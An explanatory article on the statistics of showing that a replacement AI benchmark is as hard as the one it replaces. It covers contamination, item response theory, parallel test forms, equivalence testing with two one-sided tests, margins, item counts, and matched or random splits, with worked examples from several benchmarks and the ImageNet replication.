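# Testing whether two evaluation sets are equally difficult

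## What it means for two test sets to be equally hard

A test set is a fixed collection of questions or tasks that yields one score, usually the percentage that a test taker gets right. AI companies publish these scores to show what their models can do, and outsiders compare them to track progress. Once the questions are public, copies of them end up in the text used to train later models. Researchers call this contamination, and because of it a high score may come partly from memory. The usual remedy is to write a new set, but it is then unclear whether the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

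Suppose a model scored 80% on the old test set and 75% on its replacement. The model may have memorised some of the old answers, in which case 75% is closer to its real level, or the new questions may be harder. Either could easily cause a five-point drop, so we can't tell the cause from the scores alone.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports how scores change when evaluators give no credit for questions that a model can reproduce from memory. The score of the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash (the model before its maker tunes it into an assistant) falls from 70.1% to 63.7% on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, but by only a quarter of a point on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The method is harsh because the model might have answered some of those questions correctly without having seen them.

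The questions can change a score much more. In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from public code repositories, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks. The best score on the old set was 80.9%, while leading models had initially scored 23.3% on the new one. Part of that gap was deliberate, since the new set's designers wanted longer tasks. But a later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the new tasks were broken, many because the automatic checks rejected correct solutions, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Subtracting the broken tasks would not correct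 the scores, because the top pass rate had reached 80.3% by then, so models must have been passing at least a third of the broken tasks.

### Hard for whom?

Educational testers, and now AI evaluators, call a single question or task an *item*. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, treats every evaluation as a table with test takers in the rows and items in the columns. The test taker in a trivia quiz is a model, but in a programming test it is a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts. An evaluator who changes the scaffold and the questions together therefore changes both the test taker and the test. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, lists better prompting, stronger tools and updated graders among the things that can raise a score without memorisation.

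The obvious measure of an item's difficulty is the share of test takers who get it wrong, but that share depends on who took the test, and a strong group makes every item look easy. Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, have long known about this problem, which Hambleton and Jones (1993) explain in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection for AI in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, arguing that a count of failures means little without knowing how capable the failing models are.

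Evaluators therefore measure difficulty with a panel of *reference models*, and the result depends on which models are in the panel. Some panels are very small. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a study of how misleading cues sway models, rated each item by the share of three other models that answered it correctly, which allows only four levels of difficulty.

Difficulty also depends on whether people or language models are taking the test. A school board could correctly show that two sets are equally hard for sixteen-year-olds, and the sets might still be unequal for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared difficulties estimated from models' answers with several human measures, including expert ratings of easy, medium and hard. Most of the human measures correlated only weakly with the models' results. Some items were easy for people but hard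 for models from several families, and others were hard for people but easy for models. Asking a model to estimate how hard questions are for people does not solve the problem either. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of how hard questions are for students had a correlation of 0.34 with the real difficulties, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1.

### From difficulty to score

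Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models single answers, puts test takers and items on one scale. A test taker's position on the scale is its *ability*, and an item's position is its *difficulty*. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the distance between the two:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

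A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 12% if it is two units below.

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing, and somebody has to choose where zero lies. The common choice is the average ability of some population (Livingston, 2020, *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*). In an early application of the theory to language processing, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016, *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*) used nearly a thousand online crowd workers as the population for each of two sets of 90 items. On such a scale, an ability of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above the average worker.

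The one-parameter model simplifies heavily by assuming that only one trait of the test taker and one trait of the item matter. Livingston grants that the assumption about items is often false, but says the model works fairly well most of the time on the exams that use it. Richer models also account for lucky guesses and for how sharply an item separates strong test takers from weak ones.

The expected score on a whole set is the average of this curve over the difficulties of the set's items. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, wrote that the relation between score and ability "is not a simple one" and showed that it depends on the difficulties of the items and on how they correlate. Sun and colleagues describe a benchmark as a set of equal weights along the difficulty scale, one for each item, and the score as a model's performance curve averaged under those weights. If two models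 perform equally well on easy items but very differently on hard ones, they will score nearly the same on a set made mostly of easy items.

A small example shows how much the spread matters. Every item in set A has difficulty 0. In set B half the items have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty +2, so the average difficulty is 0 there too. The curve gives these expected scores:

| Ability of the model | Set A | Set B |
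|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 39% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% |

An evaluator who tried both sets on a single model of ability 0 would find no difference and might declare them equal. But switching a model of ability 2 from A to B would lower its score by 14 points, while a weak model would score higher on B. Because the easier set depends on the model's ability, it makes no sense to ask which of the two is harder overall.

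### Four claims behind one phrase

The claim that two sets are equally hard can mean any of four things. The weakest is *equal averages*, meaning that some stated population has the same mean score on both. Sets A and B meet this condition for a population with half its members at ability −1 and half at ability +1. The mean is 50% on each set, but every member scores 12 points higher on one set than on the other. Equal averages are therefore enough for reporting how that population is doing, but they don't help with tracking a single model.

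*Equal difficulty distributions* is a stronger claim. It means that the two sets have the same share of items at every level of difficulty, which A and B do not. If the one-parameter curve holds, equal distributions guarantee equal expected scores for any model, because the expected score is the curve averaged over the difficulties. If the curve doesn't hold, expected scores can differ even when the distributions are equal. For example, two sets might have identical difficulties, but one is multiple-choice with four options and the other requires free answers. A model that knows nothing will score about 25% on the multiple-choice set by guessing and close to zero on the other.

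An evaluator usually needs to show that *each test taker has the same expected score on both sets*. If that holds and a model scores five points lower after the switch, the cause is chance or the model itself, including anything it had memorised from the old set, rather than harder questions. This condition comes from classical test theory, which is older than item response theory and works with whole scores. The classical theory splits an observed score X into a true score T and an error E, so that X = T + E. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define the true score as the average a test taker would get over endless replications of the test, and they reject the idea that it reveals some real quantity behind the scores. Forms of a test are "tau-equivalent" if each test taker has the same true score on all of them. Lee and Harris credit the term to Lord and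 Novick (1968), in *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*, the standard treatment of the classical theory.

*Parallelism* also requires equal measurement error. Lord and Novick call two measurements parallel when their true scores are identical and their errors are independent with equal variance. Suppose one set has 100 items and another has 400, all of difficulty 0. A model of ability 0 has an expected score of 50% on both, but its actual score typically differs from that by 5 points on the short set and 2.5 on the long one. If the pass mark is 60%, the model will pass by luck in about 3% of runs on the short set and practically never on the long one. Item difficulties also affect measurement error. If sets A and B have 100 items each, the same model's score typically varies by 5 points on A but by about 3.2 on B, because it nearly always gets B's easy half right and its hard half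 wrong.

The size of the error depends on what counts as a replication. Running a model again on the same items shows only the randomness in its answers. If each replication instead draws new items from a common pool, the random choice of items adds to the error. Lee and Harris call test forms drawn this way randomly parallel. Such forms are equally difficult on average over many draws, but any particular pair can still differ in difficulty.

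Some pairs of sets fail these conditions and are still usable. Melià (2000), in *La cuestión de las mediciones paralelas*, describes relationships weaker than parallelism. In one, true scores on the two sets differ by a constant, so that every model loses, say, five points. In a weaker one, true scores are related by a straight line. Melià argues that any relationship weaker than parallelism calls for some form of equating, the adjustment exam boards use to make scores on different forms interchangeable. A constant difference is the easiest case, because it preserves the ranking of the models and the gaps between them. Leaks can come close to this pattern. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found, across 47 public models, that contamination mostly raised scores without changing the order. Scores on sets A and B are not related even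 by a straight line. As ability rises from 0 to 1 to 2, the score on A gains 23 points and then 15, while the score on B gains 11 and then 13.

Melià doubts that anyone can prove that test forms are parallel. Statisticians can check whether several forms have equal means, variances and correlations, and can reject parallelism if they don't. But finding no significant difference doesn't establish that these statistics are equal, and even exact equality would leave the true scores undetermined.

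This objection is fair for exams but weaker for AI models. Lee and Harris note that retesting people assumes away memory, practice and fatigue. A model restarted from the same state carries none of these from one run to the next, so an evaluator can run it fifty times on each set and estimate its expected scores as precisely as the budget allows. But this establishes expected scores only for the models on the panel. "Every test taker" also includes next year's models, which are usually the reason for having the new set.

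### Matching the content is a separate matter

Two sets can cover the same subjects in the same proportions and still differ in difficulty. Evaluators often cite matching content to defend a new set, but it does not make scores comparable. Two algebra sets, for example, can match topic for topic while one requires a single step per problem and the other requires six. Melià makes the general point that similar format and content do not make measurements parallel. Matching content is also unnecessary for comparing scores. A set on algebra and a set on geometry could give every model the same expected score, provided that performance on both depends on one underlying ability.

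Two sets can have the same average score across models even though each model scores differently on them. For example, if one model gets 80% of algebra items and 40% of geometry items right, and another gets 40% and 80%, both score 60% on a set with equal parts of each subject. On an algebra-only set, they score 80% and 40%. The average is still 60%, but each model's score has moved by 20 points. Matching the sets' content guards against this. Content also determines what a score measures. Hambleton and Jones include "the same content" in their definition of parallel forms, and Melià reports that the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen required two tests to meet a psychological criterion as well as a statistical one.

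*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* shows how an evaluator can handle sets that match on neither count. With no misleading cue present, the models it tested answered 62% of the English items correctly and 48% of the items in Indian languages. The two sets came from different benchmarks, and the paper notes that they may differ in subject mix, difficulty, answer options and translation. It therefore does not attribute the 14-point gap to language, and says that isolating the effect of language would take a matched, translated set.

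## Deciding how close is close enough, and how many items that takes

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 old items right and 72 of 100 new ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −4 to +20 points, so the new set could be anywhere from 4 points easier to 20 points harder. A standard significance test finds no significant difference (p = 0.18), but that doesn't show that the two sets are equally hard.

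A significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no difference. With few items, they rarely do, even when a difference exists. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and nearly all of those articles relied on a nonsignificant result. But with very large samples, even a half-point gap becomes significant, though it would change nobody's decision.

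A test can rule out differences large enough to matter, but it can't show that a difference is exactly zero. The evaluator therefore has to choose an *equivalence margin* before testing, which is the largest difference they will treat as negligible.

### Two one-sided tests

With a margin of 5 points, the evaluator tests two claims: that the new set is at least 5 points harder, and that it is at least 5 points easier. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the evaluator concludes that the difference is smaller than the margin. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests, or TOST. It comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Papers that use it usually cite Schuirmann (1987).

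The 90% confidence interval gives the same answer. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the sets pass. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at one end of the interval. If a model scores 80% on 1,100 old items and 79% on 1,100 new ones, the interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to +3.8 points, so the sets pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 3.

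A failed equivalence test doesn't show that two sets differ. Lakens lists four possible outcomes, and all four occur in a test in *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages. *M-GATE* tests whether a model's scores at temperature 0, where it always picks the likeliest next word, represent its scores at the default setting, which adds some randomness. Five models answered the same items, about 600 per task in six languages, once at temperature 0 and three times at the default. With a margin of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, four of the five models passed the equivalence test on each task.

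| Model and task | 90% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, grammar | −0.023 to +0.021 | Equivalent, no detectable difference |
| Grok 4.3, translation | −0.046 to −0.020 | Equivalent, with a small real difference |
| Qwen 3.6 Max, translation | −0.052 to −0.029 | Different, equivalence not shown |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, grammar | −0.065 to −0.002 | Undetermined |

DeepSeek's result counts as undetermined because a 95% interval, the usual standard for detecting a difference, would barely include zero. Undetermined results are common. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between a language model and a compressed version of it. About seven in ten showed neither equivalence within a margin of 2 points nor a detectable difference.

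### Choosing the margin

The choice of margin can determine whether results count as equivalent. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI maths tutors, compared six experimental conditions in pairs, with 530 dialogues per condition. Only 3 of the 15 pairs were equivalent with a margin of 5 points, but all 15 were with a margin of 10.

An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the results can get almost any answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the narrowest margin each result would have passed, but calls these figures "exclusion bounds" and does not use them to declare equivalence. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance.

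Regulators often set the margin in drug trials, but AI researchers have to justify their own, and their reasons vary in quality. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare the eight models whose answers deviated most on its fidelity measure, because 30 to 48 points separated them from the high-fidelity group. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. The 5-point margin is well justified because it is tied to the gaps that readers care about. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point rating scale, partly because annotators typically disagree by more than that. That reason is weaker because disagreements over single ratings largely average out over many texts.

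Lakens suggests that researchers with no theory or costs to guide them use the narrowest margin that the sample they can collect will support. With 100 observations per group, that margin is 0.414 standard deviations. For a model that gets 80% of items right, this is about 17 percentage points, which would be too wide to be useful for a replacement test set.

A better rule is to base the margin on how the new set will be used, and keep it well below the smallest score gap that anyone will want to interpret. Suppose an older model scored 70% on the old set and a newer one scores 75% on the new set. The 5-point gap combines the difference between the models with the difference between the sets. Sampling error aside, if the sets differ by at most 2 points, the newer model accounts for at least 3 points of the gap, but if they could differ by 5, the whole gap could be due to the new set being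 easier.

M-GATE's translation test would not meet this standard. Its margin of 0.05 equals 0.2 points on the original rating scale of 1 to 5. Before Burkert and colleagues picked out a harder subset, the average scores of four strong recent models ranged from 4.33 to 4.51, a gap of 0.18 points. A shift small enough to pass the test could therefore exceed the gap between the best and worst of those models.

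A margin in percentage points also means different things at different score levels. A drop from 60% to 58% means 5% more errors, but a drop from 95% to 93% means 40% more. If a model fails nearly every item on both sets, the sets will pass the equivalence test even if one would be far harder for a stronger model. The result is informative only for models whose scores are far enough from 0% and 100% to reveal a difference between the sets.

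### The number of items

For two independent sets of equal size, the number of items needed in each is

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

Here p is the share of items that the model gets right, and the margin is a fraction, so 5 points is 0.05. A single right-or-wrong answer has variance p(1 − p), so the difference between two scores has variance 2p(1 − p)/n. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each one-sided test. The 1.282 gives an 80% chance of passing if the true difference is zero. It corresponds to 10% in each tail because the estimate can be too high or too low, which splits the 20% chance of failure in two. Lakens gives the same formula with the margin in standard deviations.

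| Margin | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,700 | 1,100 | 620 |
| 3 points | 4,750 | 3,050 | 1,700 |
| 2 points | 10,700 | 6,850 | 3,850 |
| 1 point | 42,800 | 27,400 | 15,400 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. Many AI test sets are much too small for the narrow margins. Two sets of 500 items, the size of SWE-bench Verified, support a margin no narrower than about 7.4 points for a model that gets 80% right. Writing more new items helps only to a limited extent because the size of the old set is fixed. With 500 old items and an unlimited supply of new ones, the margin is still about 5.2 points.

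These counts are also too low if the two sets differ at all in difficulty, and they rarely match exactly. If the new set is really 1 point harder and the margin is 2 points, 6,850 items per set give only a 42% chance of passing. Bringing the chance back to 80% takes about 19,800 items per set.

### English and Korean puzzles as two test sets

In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the one an evaluator with a replacement set needs. NOLLI is a set of computer-generated logic puzzles in English and Korean. Eight of its puzzle types, such as Sudoku and Minesweeper, use the same generator and settings in both languages, with 2,400 items per language. Choi and colleagues tested 15 models but left three out of the equivalence analysis because those three scored below 3% overall.

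They set the margin at 10 points, the same tolerance they had used to tune the puzzle generator. They had tuned it so that a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved roughly 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones, each within 10 points. The gap between English and Korean ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points across the 12 remaining models, and all 12 passed.

The result supports the claim that the choice of language doesn't move a puzzle from one difficulty level to another. It is much weaker evidence that scores are interchangeable across languages. On the English puzzles, the three strongest models scored 83.4%, 79.6% and 75.8%, so a 10-point shift could reverse their order. The 2,400 items per language were enough to support a stricter margin of about 4 points, even for a model that gets half of them right. Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have failed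 with a 5-point margin because their 90% intervals reach about 7 points.

Choi and colleagues also generated new puzzles from the same settings, as a maker of a replacement set would, with 50 for each of 24 combinations of task and difficulty level. The reference model's accuracy stayed inside the target band in 20 combinations and missed it by at most 7 points in the other four. This is encouraging, but each comparison is small. When accuracy is near 50%, the 90% interval for the gap between 100 original puzzles and 50 new ones extends about 14 points each way, so even identical accuracy on the two sets would have failed a test with a 10-point margin.

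### When both conditions use the same items

Studies that compare two models on one set use far fewer items. A hard item is hard for both models, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The remaining variation depends on the share of items that only one model gets right, and this share replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compares this design to medical studies that test the same patients before and after a treatment.

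If a model gets 80% of items right, then in 32% of pairs of unrelated items it will get one right and the other wrong. Singh found that a compressed model and its original typically disagreed on 14% of items in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and on 4.8% in GPQA, a set of harder science questions. GPQA therefore needs fewer items than MMLU, even though it is harder.

Singh's published item counts are too low to give the stated 80% power. Singh uses 0.842 where Lakens's formula has 1.282, which assumes that the estimate can stray too far in only one direction. With the published counts, the chance of passing when the true difference is zero is about 60%, and reaching 80% takes 1.39 times as many items.

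| Benchmark | Margin | Singh's count | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 2 points | 749 | 1,040 |
| MMLU | 2 points | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 3 points | 825 | 1,140 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 2 points | 1,855 | 2,570 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 1 point | 7,420 | 10,280 |

These counts don't apply to a replacement set, because it shares no items with the old one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares separate sets to school exams from two different years, where one year's questions may have been easier.

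An evaluator can recover some of the advantage by writing each new item as a counterpart to an old one. Three of NOLLI's puzzle types are paired this way, with 900 puzzles that have the same underlying solution in both languages. All 12 models passed the paired equivalence test too, though an ordinary paired test also detected differences of at most 4.8 points for four of them. How many items pairing saves depends on how well a model's result on one item predicts its result on the counterpart.

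### These items, or all items like them

The formula for two independent sets treats the items as random draws from a larger supply, which an evaluator may not need. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. As NIST's *New Report* summarises them, benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a set, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider confidence intervals, because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

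Averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise, which is Wang's term for the randomness in a model's answers, but not data noise, which comes from the choice of questions.

Take a model that averages 80% on each of two sets of 1,000 items. Suppose its chance of success varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.30. Then the standard error of the difference between its two scores is:

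| Runs per item | For these exact items | For items like these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 0.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |

If the two sets are final and the claim concerns one model's expected scores on them, a hundred runs measure the difference almost exactly. If the evaluator wants to claim that a way of writing items produces equally hard sets, perhaps in order to write another set next year, the standard error never falls below 1.3 points, however many runs there are, so the results can't support a margin under about 4 points. For a 2-point margin, even unlimited runs would only reduce the number of items needed per set from 6,850 to about 3,850.

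Repeated runs help much more when two models answer the same items. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, the smallest significant difference is 11 points with one run and no pairing of results by problem. Averaging over runs lowers it to 8 points, and averaging and pairing together lower it to between 2 and 4.

### Why a larger panel doesn't replace more items

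Adding reference models doesn't make up for a small test set, because the models all answer the same items. If the new set happens to contain too many hard items, most of the models will score lower on it, and adding more models won't change that. Suppose ten models each answer 1,000 items in each set. A formula that treats the 10,000 answers per set as independent gives a standard error of about 0.6 points for the difference, which is too small because it ignores the overlap in items.

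Suppose the share of models that pass an item varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.30. With 1,000 items in each set, the standard error of the difference in average scores is then at least 0.30 × √(2/1,000), or 1.3 points, however many models are tested. Testing more models is useful for checking whether the match holds across different kinds of test taker, but it doesn't replace adding items.

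The number of items can be misleading, as in the tutoring study. *MisconceptDialogue* used a test for independent samples, but its 530 dialogues per condition came from five models in 106 scenarios. Treating five dialogues from one scenario as independent makes the intervals too narrow. The conditions probably also shared their scenarios, and ignoring that would make the intervals too wide, so it's hard to say whether they are too narrow or too wide overall.

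The fixed-or-general question also applies to the panel. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) used three language models to rate how appropriate language learners' responses were. One measure of the ratings' reliability was 0.93 if the three models were treated as a sample of language models in general, and 0.98 if the claim covered only those three. The higher figure is valid only for the narrower claim. Similarly, a match shown on 12 models extends to future models only if the 12 can count as a sample of them, and companies' current products are hardly a random sample of next year's.

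### Clusters and many models

Items within a set are often related. Several questions may share a reading passage, or several programming tasks may come from one code repository, and a model that misreads the passage may miss all of its questions. If n items come in groups of k, and results within a group have correlation r, the set gives as much information as n / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent items. For example, 1,000 items in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3, give as much information as about 455 independent items. Wang cites Miller (2024) for a correction that accounts for this clustering.

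M-GATE's translation test may have this problem, because its 600 items per model are 100 English sentences translated into six languages. If temperature affects some sentences more than others in every language, the test has fewer than 600 independent items and its intervals are too narrow. Qwen narrowly failed even with these intervals, and Grok, whose interval ended at −0.046, might have failed with wider ones.

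An evaluator with several reference models should test each one separately, because large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the panel's average. Running many tests usually calls for a correction, since each is another chance of a false result, but whether equivalence tests need one depends on the claim. An evaluator who claims that the sets match for all 12 models needs no correction. If the sets don't actually match for one model, the evaluator will make that false claim only if the model passes by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. An evaluator who instead lists the models that passed should correct, because there are up to 12 chances to include a wrong one.

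Choi and colleagues did correct, using Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of 12 p-values by 12, the next by 11, and so on. The correction didn't change their verdict, since the largest corrected p-value was 0.0003. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) leaves equivalence tests out of its correction, partly on the grounds that correcting would be "lenient in the wrong direction". But in TOST a correction is stricter, because it makes equivalence harder to declare. The objection would make sense for ordinary significance tests, where a correction can cause real differences to be missed.

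Requiring every model to pass takes more items, even without a correction. If each of 12 models has an 80% chance of passing and their results are independent, all 12 pass only 7% of the time. Results on shared items tend to be positively correlated, so the true figure is higher, but an evaluator can't count on that. With a margin of 3 points and models that each get about 80% of items right, guaranteeing an 80% chance that all 12 pass takes about 5,800 items per set instead of 3,050.

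## Building the second set to match the first

Evaluators can get a second test set in three ways. They can write a large pool of items first, split it at random and keep one part secret. They can wait until the first set leaks and then repeat the procedure that produced it. Or they can reword the old items or change the numbers in them. Only a random split gives both sets the same distribution by design, but evaluators have to plan for it before they publish anything.

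### Splitting one pool at random

If chance alone decides which set an item goes into, no property of the items can systematically favour one set, whether it is topic, length or something nobody thought to measure. The sets will still differ by luck, but the evaluator can calculate how large the difference is likely to be. Suppose again that the share of models that pass an item varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.30. Two random halves of 500 items each will then typically differ by 1.9 points in average score, and by more than 3.7 points about one time in twenty.

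Evaluators can also directly measure how much difficulty varies by chance. In a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, the leading submissions made slightly larger errors on the 3,600 public test samples than on the 8,400 private ones. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) attributed this to the public samples happening to include a larger share of hard examples. To see how large such chance differences are, they split the private samples in half at random and compared the halves.

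Balancing the two sets by topic makes them less likely to differ in difficulty by chance. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) built 1,670 items from Thai court decisions in 17 domains of law. Their hidden test set has 500 items, with 29 or 30 from each domain, and their public validation set of 498 items is balanced in the same way.

They keep the other 672 items in reserve, but the reserve can't supply another set with the same mix of domains. Securities and finance has only 56 items, and the test set uses at least 29 of them, leaving at most 27 for the validation set and the reserve combined. The overall score is the plain average of the 17 domain scores, so a domain with too few items or none would change what the score means. Building three interchangeable sets would require a pool with enough items for all three in even the smallest domain.

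The best time to compare the parts is before publishing either of them, when neither can have leaked. *MMLU-CF* (2024), a broad multiple-choice test designed to resist contamination, reports that before its validation part became public, 96% of the score differences between the two parts were below 1 point. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.98 between models' accuracies on its validation and test sets. This is weaker evidence of equal difficulty, because the correlation would be 1 even if one set were exactly 10 points harder for every model.

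Once one half is public, the comparison is harder to interpret. In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) randomly split 1,000 tool-use tasks into equal public and private halves and tested 20 models. Only one model did better on the private half, by 0.8 points, while the largest gap in favour of the public half was 9.6 points. Their averages by developer imply an overall gap of a little under 6 points in favour of the public half.

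A gap that size is unlikely to be luck. Even if the models all passed or all failed each task together, a random split would typically produce a gap of only about 3 points. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason for an audit, not as proof of memorisation.

### Calibrated sets instead of random ones

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 has public, semi-private and private evaluation sets designed to be equally difficult. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. In the first version of the benchmark, the public evaluation set was generally easier than the private one. To avoid this, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and divided the puzzles so that average human accuracy differed by at most 1 point between the three sets.

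Chollet and colleagues preferred new puzzles for the private sets and left previously published ones public, rather than splitting the puzzles at random, so the evidence that the sets match comes only from the human results. Between 2 and 10 people attempted each puzzle. If the typical number was six, chance alone would shift the measured gap between two sets of 120 puzzles by about 2 points, so a measured gap of 1 point doesn't establish that the true gap is that small. The calibration also used only human results, and difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for models.

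One AI system's scores are consistent with equal difficulty but are a weak test of it. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private one. With 120 puzzles, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 4 points. The rules for the semi-private run also restricted the system's use of code tools, which Land says reduced its accuracy.

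The next version no longer uses matched sets. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the public set as a demonstration that doesn't cover all the game mechanics in the private set. This makes it harder to tune a system to the private games, but it also means that a public score no longer predicts a private one.

### Repeating the original procedure

Most old test sets have no matching set that was kept hidden. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that if a dataset had been split at random and one part hidden for years, researchers could use that part to test directly whether models had become overfitted to the benchmark. They knew of no such split for ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by the object they show. Researchers had spent almost ten years improving their models on the same images, so Recht and colleagues built a new set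 by copying the original procedure.

The photographs in the second set came from Flickr, like those in the first, and had similar upload dates. Online workers saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a named object, such as a goldfish, following instructions modelled on the original ones. At least ten workers judged each image. The share who selected it is its *selection frequency*, a rough measure of how easily people recognise the object.

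For each kind of object, Recht and colleagues estimated how selection frequencies were spread among the old images and chose ten new images with the same spread. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones had to come from that range. They then removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

By this measure, the new set of 10,000 images looked slightly easier than the old one, with an average selection frequency of 0.73 compared with 0.71. Yet the models' accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the new set, on average. The model that did best on the old set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

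Chance could explain about 1 point of that. Overfitting was the obvious suspect, but it should have hurt the newest models most, since their designers had had the most opportunity to tune them to the old images. Instead, the ranking barely changed, and each point of progress on the old set was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They also built two other sets from the same candidates, which showed how strongly the selection rule affects scores:

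| Rule for choosing new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old spread | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest for each object | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A uniform shift in difficulty fits the individual scores well. Recht and colleagues sketch a model similar to the ability-and-difficulty curve, but with a normal curve instead of a logistic one. In that model, if difficulties are equally spread in both sets, every test taker moves the same distance along the curve. The published accuracies convert to a move of 0.36 standard deviations for the best model and 0.31 for AlexNet, a much weaker one that fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. A method that predates modern neural networks moved 0.32, falling from 35.1% to 24.1%.

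The pattern doesn't rule out overfitting altogether. Recht and colleagues point out that overfitting could have cost every model roughly the same amount.

### Why matching on a noisy measure leaves a difference

It was still unclear why a set matched on selection frequency was so much harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching itself.

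Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people in general would select an image. If an image from a poor pool gets a high score, part of that score is probably luck. Classical test theory has a formula for this:

expected true value = m + r(x − m)

Here x is the measured value and m is the average of the pool the item came from. The *reliability* r is the share of the variation in measured values that reflects true differences. With r = 0.8, m = 0.5 and x = 0.7, the expected true value is 0.66.

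Now suppose the old set has an average of 0.8 and the same reliability. An old image that also measured 0.7 probably scored below its true value by chance, and its expected true value is 0.8 + 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.8) = 0.72. The two images have the same measured value, but the new one's true value is 0.06 lower on average. This difference is the same at every measured value and equals (1 − r) times the gap between the two pools' averages.

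Such a gap arose with ImageNet because its makers had already filtered their candidates and kept the clearest images, whereas the new candidates came unfiltered from Flickr. Engstrom and colleagues show, in a simplified model, that the new set becomes a mixture of the distribution the evaluator wanted and the raw pool. The wanted share is n / (n + α + β), where n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe the spread of the pool. With α = β = 2, ten workers per image produce a set that is 71% wanted distribution and 29% raw pool. The wanted share rises to 91% with forty workers, but it never reaches 100% with any finite number.

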